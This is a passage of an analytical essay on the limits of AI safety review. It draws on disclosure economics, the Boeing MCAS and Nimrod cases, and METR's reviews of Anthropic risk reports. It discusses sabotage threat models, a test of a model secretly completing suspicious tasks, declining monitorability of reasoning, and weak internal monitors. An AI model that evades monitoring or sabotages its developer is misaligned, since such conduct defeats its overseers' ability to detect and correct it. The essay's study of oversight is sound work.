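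Testing before release has a fixed end date, so overloaded reviewers will probably run fewer experiments and miss more problems. Reviews of written reports after release can run late, as METR's often have, so overload will probably mainly cause longer waits. These delays can still be bad if the developer releases its next model before the review is finished.

The size of the effects doesn't carry over to AI oversight. The 10-to-19-point rise in the patent grant rate reflects a particular set of rules, quotas and starting hours. AI oversight has no equivalent of the grant rate and no agreed standard for counting wrong decisions. Frakes and Wasserman could compare American decisions with those of two better-funded patent offices, but two institutes testing the same AI model may be looking for different problems, so a disagreement between them doesn't show which was hurried.

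There are also too few reviews for a similar study of AI. Suppose that unhurried reviews find a serious problem in 50% of cases and hurried ones in 40%. A study would need nearly 400 reviews of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The earlier example, with thirty models a year and four reviews each, would produce 120 reviews a year, so the study would take more than six years. By then the models and the methods for testing them would have changed.

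### Would thin review of AI models make sense?

Lemley's argument is weakest for frontier models because they are few and widely used. A reviewer can't assume that most of them will be forgotten, as most patents are. The argument works better for less capable models, which may need only a quick look.

AI models also get some of the later checking that Lemley's argument relied on, from public use and covert tests like GAO's. But this checking begins only after people can misuse the model. It comes too late for an open model with a dangerous capability, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

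A rough calculation shows how much a longer review would have to achieve. If *c* is the cost of the review, *L* is the size of the harm it might prevent and *p* is the chance that it prevents that harm, the review is worth doing when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

A review that takes four person-months costs about $117,000, using IFP's figure of $350,000 a year for a technical employee. If the harm is $1 billion, the DeepMind reviewers' threshold for "severe", the review pays for itself if *p*, its chance of preventing that harm, is more than $117,000 ÷ $1 billion, or about 1 in 8,500. At 120 reviews a year, the reviews would pay for themselves by preventing one such harm every 71 years.

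This makes reviewers look very cheap, but it leaves out the developer's time and any delay to the release. If holding a model back for a few weeks cost the developer and its customers $100 million, the review would need about a 1 in 10 chance of preventing a $1 billion harm to justify the delay, and few reviews would have a chance that high. The case for thorough review is therefore much stronger when reviewers can start early or work while the model is in use than when the release has to wait for them.

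The calculation also depends on whether officials act on what reviewers find. If they pay little attention to the results, as they did with the US centre's in June, *p* is close to zero and a longer review wastes money.

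## What will a developer show a reviewer who cannot check everything?

Developers know that reviewers are short of time, and they can plan their submissions accordingly. Economic theory predicts that a reviewer who can check everything will learn even the bad news, because the reviewer will assume the worst about a developer that stays silent. When the reviewer can check only part of a submission, a developer can gain by leaving bad news out or making it hard to find, without saying anything false.

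### Why bad news comes out when readers can check

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the basic argument, which economists call the unravelling result, in 1981. Suppose every model's safeguards deserve a score from 1 to 10, and all scores are equally common. The developer knows its model's score and can either publish it with proof or say nothing, but can't fake it. Readers want to estimate the score accurately, and the developer wants their estimate to be as high as possible.

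If every developer stayed silent, readers would assume the average score, 5.5. Any developer with a 6 or more would then do better to publish. The silent developers would then all have scores of 1 to 5, so readers would lower their estimate to 3, and developers with a 4 or 5 would publish too. The estimate would fall to 2, so developers with a 3 would publish, and then to 1.5, so developers with a 2 would publish. Only developers with a 1 have nothing to gain from publishing, and readers can identify them by their silence.

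Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) list two assumptions behind this result. The first is that the company always has the information and readers know it does. The second is that disclosure has no drawbacks for the company. Both are doubtful for AI. A developer that never ran a test has no result to publish, and outsiders can't easily distinguish it from one that ran the test and hid the result. Publishing can also reveal trade secrets or security details, so even a developer with good results may have a reason to withhold them.

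### What changes when attention is scarce

The argument also assumes that readers notice each omission and work out what it means. *Disclosure to a Credulous Audience* (Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh, 2004) models observers who must divide their attention between what companies disclose and what they leave out. In the model, companies don't disclose everything, and observers end up too optimistic.

The scoring example shows why. Suppose that four readers in ten overlook the silence and go on assuming 5.5, while the other six correctly estimate the average score of the silent developers. If developers with scores of 1, 2 and 3 stay silent, the average estimate of their scores is

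0.4 × 5.5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.4.

Readers think the silent developers deserve 3.4 on average, so a developer with a 3 is better off silent and one with a 4 is better off publishing. The unravelling therefore stops at 4, and the developers who stay silent deserve only 2 on average.

A law that requires disclosure would stop a developer from withholding information, but the developer could still choose how to present it. *Limited Attention, Information Disclosure, and Financial Reporting* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2002 draft, published 2003) studies how companies choose to present information to investors with limited attention. For example, a company that paid employees in share options could subtract the cost from its profits or mention it only in a note. An investor with unlimited time would reach the same conclusion either way, but one who read only the profit figure would think better of the company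 if it used the note.

*Disclosure and Investor Inattention* (Bertomeu, Hu and Liu, 2023) found that companies become more likely to disclose as investors' attention rises from a low level, but less likely as it rises beyond some point. If the same holds for AI, hiring more reviewers could at first encourage developers to volunteer information and later discourage them.

### Who should choose what to check?

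A reviewer who can't check everything has to decide what to check, or let the developer decide. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) studied a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request. Whether the listener should accept depends on two facts that only the speaker knows, and the listener can check at most one of them. They looked for the rule that gives the listener the best chance of making the right decision. A rule covers what the speaker may say, which fact the listener checks and when the listener accepts.

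Suppose that a model has two safeguards, each with a strength from 0 to 1, and that all combinations are equally likely. A release is justified if the two strengths add up to at least 1. The reviewer can measure only one safeguard.

| Rule | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer measures one at random and accepts 1/2 or more | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Developer picks which one, reviewer accepts 1/2 or more | 25% | 0% | 25% |
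| Developer picks which one, reviewer accepts 2/3 or more | 11.1% | 5.6% | 16.7% |

When the developer picks, it offers its stronger safeguard. A reviewer who keeps the old standard of 1/2 makes no fewer mistakes than before, and all of them now favour the developer. A reviewer who raises the standard to 2/3 makes a third fewer mistakes, because the higher standard allows for the other safeguard being weaker than the one on offer. With a standard of *t*, where *t* is at least 1/2, the share of wrong decisions is (1 − *t*)² + (2*t* − 1)² ÷ 2, which is smallest when *t* is 2/3.

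Reviewers should therefore hold evidence that the developer chose to a higher standard than evidence they chose themselves. Even the best of these rules leads to some errors, such as passing a developer with strengths of 0.7 and 0.1 while failing one with strengths of 0.6 and 0.6.

The example favors developers because it assumes that one strong safeguard can make up for a weak one. In AI safety it often can't, since an attacker will look for the weakest point. If a release were justified only when both safeguards were adequate, a developer with one excellent safeguard and one useless one could always show the excellent one, so the reviewer would have good reason to choose which one to check.

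### Effort moves to what reviewers measure

A developer can also respond to limited checking by shifting effort toward the work that reviewers check. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained this problem in 1991 with a model of an employee who has several tasks. If the employer can measure only one task and bases pay on it, the employee will take time away from the others. An employer who cares about all the tasks may therefore do better to pay a flat salary.

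Schools that pay teachers according to test scores may get higher scores but less teaching of anything the test leaves out. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) cites similar research on companies, which suggests that requiring them to disclose information about a few aspects of a product can lead them to improve those aspects and neglect the rest.

An AI developer has a limited number of safety staff. If it knows that a reviewer will re-run its cybersecurity tests but only read about its tests for deception, an extra week of work on the cybersecurity tests will help it more in the review than a week on the deception tests. Even if the developer hides nothing, its deception tests may get less care than they would have if nobody had reviewed the model. How much this matters depends on whether staff can move between the two subjects and on how much the developer cares about safety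 for its own reasons.

### Too much information

In Wagner (2010), *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, the American law professor Wendy Wagner describes how regulators can suffer from receiving too much information. She blames Congress and the courts for not requiring anyone to filter it, which gives participants good reason to send more than an agency can use. She calls the result "information capture".

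Part of the problem comes from rules meant to keep government open. An American agency that ignores a significant comment on a proposed rule may lose in court, so its staff have to read every comment, and comments can be any length. In a later version of the article, Wagner (2011) argues that the resulting decisions are hard for anyone but the best-informed insiders to understand. Those insiders often work for the industry that the agency regulates.

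This can happen without anyone intending it, since a company's lawyers may add pages for fear that the company will later be accused of leaving something out. Jin and colleagues write that the average annual report that American public companies file with the SEC grew from about 30,000 words in 2000 to 42,000 in 2013, and that General Electric's report for 2014 ran to 257 pages. They also write that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, had disclosed some of its creative accounting in its filings, but among thousands of pages that few readers could understand.

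Wagner's argument applies less directly to voluntary AI reviewers, who have no legal duty to answer every page and can tell a developer to send a shorter report. But they still can't know which pages are safe to skip until someone has read them.

Length and complexity aren't reliable signs of bad faith either. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, argue that managers sometimes use complex reports to obscure and sometimes to tell investors more. A frontier model is complicated, and a short report on one could easily leave out what an expert reader most needs. A technical appendix may overwhelm a reviewer who lacks the time to read it, even though it would help one with more time.

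### Ten claims and two checks

Suppose a developer submits ten claims. One is unsound, and the developer knows which. A reviewer has time to re-check two claims, and a re-check always exposes an unsound one. If the reviewer picks the two at random, the chance of catching the unsound claim is 20%.

Let *G* be what the developer gains if the claim gets through, and *L* what it loses if the reviewer catches it. Making the claim pays on average when

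0.8 × *G* > 0.2 × *L*.

To deter the developer, the loss must therefore be at least four times the gain. If the reviewer could check five claims, the loss would only have to equal the gain. If a re-check exposed an unsound claim only half the time, checking two claims would catch it 10% of the time, and the loss would have to be nine times the gain.

Padding the submission has the same effect as making re-checks less reliable. Suppose the reviewer has 80 hours, reading the submission takes 20, and each re-check takes 30. The developer then adds 180 pages of background. At ten minutes a page, the extra reading takes 30 hours, which leaves time for one re-check instead of two. The chance of catching the unsound claim halves to 10%, and the loss needed to deter the developer is again nine times the gain.

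The reviewer must choose at random which claims to check. If the developer knows which two will be checked, it can make those sound and put the weak one elsewhere. The reviewer then catches nothing, and no penalty is large enough to deter the developer, because it is never imposed. A reviewer can be predictable even without announcing a plan. Hurried patent examiners cut back most on the objections that take longest to prepare, and an AI developer that noticed a similar habit in its reviewers would know where they were least likely to catch a weak claim.

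Predictable checks do much less harm when the developer has made an honest mistake. If the error is equally likely to be in any of the ten claims, checking the same two every time still finds it 20% of the time. A penalty can't deter a mistake the developer doesn't know about, but it may encourage the developer to check its own work more carefully.

A reviewer who chooses claims at random can still give some a higher chance of being checked than others. Suppose the developer loses 5 units if caught, gains 5 by getting the one important claim past the reviewer when it is unsound, and gains 1 by doing the same with any of the nine minor claims. Checking every claim 20% of the time is more than enough to deter unsound minor claims, but it doesn't deter an unsound important one, from which the developer can expect to gain 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3 units.

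The reviewer could instead check the important claim half the time and each minor claim one time in six. That takes 1/2 + 9 × 1/6 = 2 checks on average, the same as before, and the developer no longer gains from making any claim falsely. To do this, the reviewer could toss a coin and check the important claim and one random minor claim on heads, or two random minor claims on tails.

The loss, *L*, is the hardest part to arrange. A voluntary reviewer can't fine anyone, so *L* is mostly damage to the developer's reputation, which occurs only if the reviewer is allowed to publish what went wrong. But fear of a large penalty may lead a developer to replace "the model cannot do this" with "we found no evidence that the model can do this", which is harder to prove false and less informative.

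### What people do in the laboratory

Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested these ideas in experiments where one person holds information and another has to guess it. In the first, reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), senders could reveal a fact or withhold it, but couldn't lie. They revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of the silence, and senders predicted this accurately on average. When receivers learned the truth after each round, behaviour moved towards the full disclosure that the unravelling result predicts.

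In the second experiment, senders had to reveal the truth but could make it hard to work out. In each round, a computer gave the sender a secret number from 1 to 10. The sender chose how many numbers, from 1 to 20, the computer would split it into. The receiver then had 60 seconds to add them up and guess the secret number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more for high ones. The main sessions had 294 participants, who played 30 rounds, sometimes as sender and sometimes as receiver. They learned the secret number after every round.

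Senders split the number into almost ten parts on average, even though the logic of unravelling implies that every sender with a number above 1 should use the simplest report, since receivers will assume the worst of a complicated one.

| Secret number | What senders mostly did | Average error in receivers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Used the maximum of 20 parts | 1.18 too high |
| 2 | Used the maximum of 20 parts | 0.94 too high |
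| 9 | Gave the number itself | 0.37 too low |
| 10 | Gave the number itself | 0.40 too low |

Receivers knew that senders used complexity to hide low numbers, and described this behavior quite accurately when asked afterwards. If they had relied only on those beliefs and ignored the sums, their guesses for reports with 15 or more parts would have averaged about 2.5. Their actual guesses averaged 4.2, and the true average was 3.7.

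Jin and colleagues attribute this mainly to overconfidence. They gave 160 participants a test of four similar sums with no sender. About 34% got all four right, but 42% thought they had. A receiver who is too confident in a sum won't lower the guess enough to allow for the sender's motives. In the abstract of the version published in *Management Science*, also called *Complex Disclosure*, they more cautiously write that the mistakes could come from overconfidence or from naivety about senders' strategies.

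Receivers had more trouble learning to deal with complexity than with withheld information. In the experiment on withheld information, repeated feedback largely solved the problem. In the experiment on complexity, receivers made somewhat smaller mistakes over time, but hiding low and middling numbers was still profitable in the second half of the session. If reviewers behave the same way, developers who are required to disclose more may simply bury bad news in complex disclosures instead of withholding it.

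These experiments differ greatly from a review of an AI model. The participants were at most 25 years old and had a minute for each sum, while reviewers are specialists with days or weeks. Reviewers can also ask for explanations, which the receivers could not do. But a safety argument is much harder to check than a sum, and reviewers rarely learn afterwards whether they were right.

Experts may instead ignore complicated disclosures altogether. Jared Williams and his co-authors argue that sophisticated investors may do this rationally, according to the University of South Florida's *Complex disclosures can backfire, even for sophisticated investors* (2026). Jin and colleagues also describe a model by Perez-Richet and Prady in which a company submits information to a certifier, such as a credit-rating agency. Complexity makes the information harder to understand, which can lead the certifier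 to lower its standard for approval, so even good companies may complicate their submissions.

### How Boeing presented MCAS

The best-documented real case comes from aviation. In 2011 Boeing decided to fit its 737 airliner with larger engines, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a pilot's command. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor on each plane triggered MCAS on two of the new 737 MAX aircraft. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

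The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the aircraft in March 2017. The agency relies heavily on Boeing employees authorised to do certification work on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the report, but it draws on Boeing's emails and records.

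In mid-2013 a group of Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, emphasising it as a new function could bring "greater certification and training impact". The group planned to keep using the name MCAS inside the company and to present it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, a system that earlier 737s had. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and a new system could have put that at risk.

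The description was technically accurate, since MCAS was part of the speed trim system. Boeing told the committee that it had hidden nothing. Its employees had repeatedly mentioned MCAS to the FAA by name, and had sometimes called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had disclosed MCAS but objected to how. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the information was so fragmented, and went to so many disconnected FAA groups, that officials had difficulty seeing what it meant. None of the 88 "issue papers" produced during FAA certification on features of the MAX specifically addressed MCAS. The panel believed that staff who fully understood MCAS would probably have required an issue paper on it, and that the paper would probably have revealed part of the danger.

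Boeing left out some important facts. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing cited this in internal documents for years but never told the FAA, and no rule specifically required it to.

The FAA also worked from outdated information about the system. On 30 March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS activate at lower speeds and move part of the tail up to 2.5 degrees, compared with 0.6 before. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed. The committee couldn't establish whether the pilot knew about it. Boeing says that it told the FAA about the wider operating range many times and that FAA staff saw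 the new version in test flights. But the international panel found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans with the change.

The Boeing case resembles that of a reviewer whose choices a developer can predict. Boeing employees knew that the FAA looked hardest at whatever was new, and describing MCAS as an addition to an old system made close review less likely. An AI developer could do the same by presenting a model as a minor update to one that reviewers had already examined.

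It is uncertain how much of this a larger FAA would have prevented. The FAA had originally kept the approval of two safety analyses covering MCAS, then delegated both to Boeing in the last few months before certification. In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that engineers in its Boeing office struggled to balance certification with oversight. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the FAA was still short of engineering resources.

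But the inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, that FAA guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old aircraft, and that the Boeing employees doing certification work were not independent enough. More engineers would not have fixed these problems. Close attention to MCAS after the crashes did not stop Boeing from interfering, either. Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that, while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, Boeing inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted when MCAS failed.

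## What do AI developers' disclosures contain and leave out?

Outsiders have rarely compared a developer's published documents with the private evidence behind them. METR has done so most often, and every risk report on METR's list of reviews came from Anthropic. METR found few important facts that Anthropic had hidden, but many arguments that the facts did not support well. These problems are milder than theory predicts when readers have little time. But Anthropic agreed to the reviews, so its documents may be better than those of developers that have not agreed to any.

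### What Anthropic told METR about Opus 4.6

Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 argued that the model was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against its developer's wishes. Anthropic said it had redacted text that would make misuse easier, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. METR read the full version and largely accepted the five redactions. It thought that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat and told the public little about the risk, although Anthropic could have published part of one with little harm. METR would have changed only one of the stated reasons, by adding operational security to the "public safety reasons" Anthropic gave for one redaction.

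Besides the redacted material, the report left out two problems that METR learned about by asking questions. One was that Anthropic's automated scan for training environments that reward a model for seeking power had failed to run on 4% of the environments. Staff gave the unscanned environments a basic check and found nothing more worrying than in the rest, which removed much of METR's doubt.

The other problem was in a test of whether the model could secretly complete a suspicious task alongside its normal work. The report described Opus 4.6 as significantly better at this than earlier models. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had flaws and that the model probably performed worse than reported. Anthropic had little reason to hide this mistake, because correcting it would have made the model look safer. The disclosure left METR slightly less worried about the ability but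 slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

METR judged the report's five redactions, but not whether Anthropic should have published everything else it shared in private and left out of the report.

METR also rated 15 of the report's claims. It found the information sufficient for all 14 claims to which that test applied, but found significant problems in the reasoning behind seven. METR calls a problem "significant" if it creates real doubt about a claim without overturning the main conclusion. Anthropic had tested the model's behaviour largely in artificial scenarios, and METR expected the model to recognise them as artificial. The report also omitted an assumption that its 2025 predecessor had stated, that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale. If that assumption is false, Anthropic's case that Claude won't sabotage research at other developers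 is much weaker.

Review improved the document. After METR commented on the February draft, Anthropic revised it, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic's argument considered dangerous goals arising mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although earlier stages of training could produce them too. METR only "mostly" agreed with the claim about training in its first review but fully agreed in the next. During the 2025 pilot, METR's list of issues fell from 17 minor and six significant to nine minor and three significant. The overall conclusion stayed the same both times.

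Because of these revisions, published reports don't reliably show what developers write when nobody checks. METR (2026) therefore recommends its review of the February draft over its review of the corrected version.

Anthropic also had some control over what METR could publish. It could veto the whole Opus 4.6 review, and METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR says nothing it removed was essential to its major conclusions. The system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, includes a summary of METR's evaluation. According to METR (2026), METR drafted the summary, Anthropic edited it, and METR approved the edited version. Much of the evidence for that evaluation also came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Readers who see METR's name in the system card could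 easily assume the work was more independent than it was.

### The survey of sixteen employees

The clearest example of a summary that looked stronger than its evidence is Anthropic's account of a staff survey. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research that they could no longer show its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic wrote in its sabotage report that none of the 16 believed it could.

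Five of the 16 had at first answered differently. According to the system card, three had said that such a replacement was likely and two had said that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different standard, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

METR later learned that one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different", but METR objected to counting a missing answer as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer.

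Even that result rules out very little, because the lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 15 had thought the chance was 40%, the result would have been the same. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any figure.

The follow-up could also change the result in only one direction. If Anthropic speaks only to employees who said yes, it can correct a yes from someone who misread the question, but it will never find a no given by the same mistake. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But it thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

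The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its opening line called the survey a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR classed this as a minor issue. It was more concerned that employees may be bad at judging how much AI could do in their own work, as its earlier experiments with software developers had suggested.

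Someone who read only the risk report would have seen "0 of 16". To find the other five answers, they would have needed the system card and time to compare the two, much as aviation officials would have had to combine scattered documents to understand Boeing's MCAS software. Anthropic had published the original answers in the system card, so none of this shows that it meant to mislead anyone.

### Two verdicts on automated research

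The survey was also central to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

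METR also found gaps in the argument. Anthropic had considered whether AI could fully automate AI research, but partial automation could also be dangerous. If models ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction, progress might still speed up enormously. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, without explicitly arguing for this.

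By August the disagreement had moved closer to the conclusion. Anthropic's early warning threshold was a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation. Anthropic said its research had become significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

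Readers cannot easily judge who was right. In the wider assessment that accompanied this review, METR could give its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the cuts to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, since competitors would want details of how a company accelerates its research. But the redacted evidence was important, unlike the five passages cut from the Opus 4.6 report. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, and added that much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation.

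### Which risks get the space

Anthropic's August report gives far more space to some subjects than to others. According to its table of contents, the main text on misalignment takes up about 59 of 186 pages, not counting a long appendix on monitoring. About 12 of those 59 pages cover the claim that severe and widespread hidden misalignment is very unlikely. The claims that harm from such misalignment would probably be contained and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low each get a page at most.

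In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) disagreed with the claim about containment, arguing that a developer that has failed to notice widespread misalignment is unlikely to have contained it. He also pointed out that the overall risk cannot be "very low" if the risk from engineered misalignment alone is "low".

The report does not include cybersecurity among its core threat models or give it its own section. Anthropic may think that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough to belong there. But recent incidents during cybersecurity tests led it to change one of the report's main conclusions, raising its rating for misalignment from very low to low.

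Anthropic also changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic's report discloses the change near the beginning, but a reader who checked only whether the models met the threshold would not learn that they might have met the old one.

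Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (2026), a commentary on AI companies' safety claims, argues that developers present value judgements as technical details. For example, when GPT-6 Astra refused a task in a test of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This choice is cautious because it risks overstating the model's capabilities rather than understating them. OpenAI's system card reports the choice but doesn't distinguish it from an ordinary detail of method.

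The same system card reports that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model, relying mainly on its alignment as the safeguard, and said it would not accept any further decline in monitorability. More testing might show how much harder monitoring had become, but someone would still have to decide how much decline is acceptable.

### Evidence from other developers

The best-known comparison across companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. The fall overstates the change because the researchers had revised their questions and added companies. The index also covers much more than safety. It measures whether a developer publishes something, not whether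 the argument is sound, so publishing "0 of 16" would count as disclosure.

Developers have published some documents late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. These releases came before California's SB 53 began requiring a transparency report with each new model, so developers may now publish cards more promptly.

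Large developers had also been hesitant to share information with the EU AI Office, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming, an official said in March 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The hesitation extended to the training data summary that the AI Act requires. One reason may be that the office could not yet enforce the rules. Developers might also fear that the summary would help copyright holders sue them, and larger developers are more attractive targets. Neither explanation depends on how closely the office would read what it received.

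The evidence is more favourable where developers have cooperated. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the joint assessment of four companies, states that, except where noted, none of them redacted anything important to its conclusions. This covers only what METR learned and wanted to publish, so it doesn't show that METR learned everything relevant.

### Long documents and the Nimrod Review

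A long safety document can still miss a serious danger. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the danger that probably destroyed it, fuel reaching a hot air duct. The people who prepared and approved the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the work largely as paperwork to confirm this.

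Haddon-Cave found the same fault in military safety cases generally. They were too long, used obscure language, and were often written only to show compliance, then left unread. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had too little part in writing them.

The Nimrod case differs from the theory of strategic complexity because the long document failed its own authors as well as its readers. An AI developer can make the same mistake if its staff start by assuming that a model is safe. They may write many pages about the risks they already have in mind and miss others. METR's confidence in Opus 4.6 also rested partly on the model's record in use, which is real evidence, but the Nimrod had a much longer record.

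### What Anthropic volunteered in August

The strongest contrary evidence is Anthropic's August 2026 report, in which the company disclosed an embarrassing failure that outsiders would probably never have found. Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to block attempts to get help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors converse with its models and rate them. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so the exchanges never reached anyone who might have reviewed them.

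Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately attacked the safeguards. Staff read all of the remaining 62 transcripts and 30 of those from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This result is reassuring only as far as the model's search was reliable, because staff read just 92 transcripts out of 133 million exchanges.

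Anthropic also corrected its February report, which had rated the risk in this area very low without considering the contractor platforms as a source. It now says the risk at the time was low rather than very low, and that it considers other unknown problems of this kind more likely because of the discovery. It also disclosed a separate incident in which contractors gained unauthorised access to its models. For about two weeks, this included access to Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological misuse.

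thezvi, who was initially sceptical of risk reports, credits Anthropic with revealing a lot that it did not have to. The report also includes unflattering details about Anthropic's internal monitoring. For instance, a filter that removes false alarms also removes most of the genuine ones in two of the categories tested. A developer trying to exploit inattentive readers would have had good reason to leave all this out, since the report would have been shorter and more flattering. Some of its length therefore reflects candour.

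Even candid disclosures can leave out important information. Before publication, Anthropic had one of its own models, with access to internal documents and messages, check the section on misalignment for omissions. The model's review described the section as largely faithful but criticised Anthropic for completely redacting an incident that the review rated among the most informative about alignment, when Anthropic could have published an abstract version. The review also described one passage as more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic printed these criticisms, called them fair and said that with more time it would have been worth addressing some of them in more detail, which suggests that a developer's own lack of time can also weaken its disclosures.

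Disclosures omit some problems because the developer doesn't know about them. Anthropic could not have disclosed the contractor gap in February if it had not yet found it. The Office of Representative Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic about incidents during the company's evaluations, noting that the earliest, in April 2026, had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic started to review its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In the same letter, the office complained that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

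### Does scarce attention explain the omissions?

No published study separates the effect of reviewers' limited attention from developers' legal, commercial and security motives. Those motives explain most of the omissions described here more simply than a plan to exploit busy readers does. Anthropic cut the evidence about automated research to keep it from competitors, and developers may have held back training-data summaries for fear of lawsuits. The "0 of 16" summary is a better candidate for an attempt to exploit busy readers, because the fuller figures were public and a hurried reader would have missed them. But overconfidence or careless writing could also explain it.

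Comparing the omissions in the February report can't show that Anthropic took less care with the sections it did not expect METR to read. METR reviewed the section on automated research but not the sections on chemical and biological weapons, and the more serious omission, the contractor gap, concerned biology. However, Anthropic apparently did not know about the gap, and METR says it lacks expertise in biology, so it might well have missed the gap too.

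A proper test would need to change only how closely reviewers look, as promotions did for patent examiners. For example, before its staff start writing a report, a developer could agree to let a random draw decide which sections an outsider will check, and tell the staff the result. Reviewers who didn't know the result would then count the significant problems in the draft of every section. If the sections that staff expected nobody to check had more problems on average, scarce attention would be the likely cause. One report has only a few sections, so the test would need many reports, preferably from several developers.

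## Does AI-assisted review save time without losing accuracy?

AI can save reviewers a lot of time on tasks whose results are quick to check, such as finding a passage in a long report. In a serious review, reviewers spend most of their time judging whether the evidence supports the claims, and studies of whether AI helps with this have had mixed results. Recent models have written better criticism of research papers than paid experts, but few studies have measured the hours saved, and nobody seems to have published a similar test on a frontier developer's safety case.

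| Task | What the AI produces | How a reviewer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding passages | A quotation and a page number | Open the page |
| Checking completeness | A list of missing items | Search for each item, though the list itself may have gaps |
| Comparing versions | A list of changes that matter | Read both versions of each passage |
| Reading test transcripts | A few flagged transcripts | Read those, and test the search on known examples |
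| Re-running tests | New results | Inspect the code and repeat some runs |
| Judging an argument | A verdict with reasons | Work through the argument again |

### Elsa at the US drug regulator

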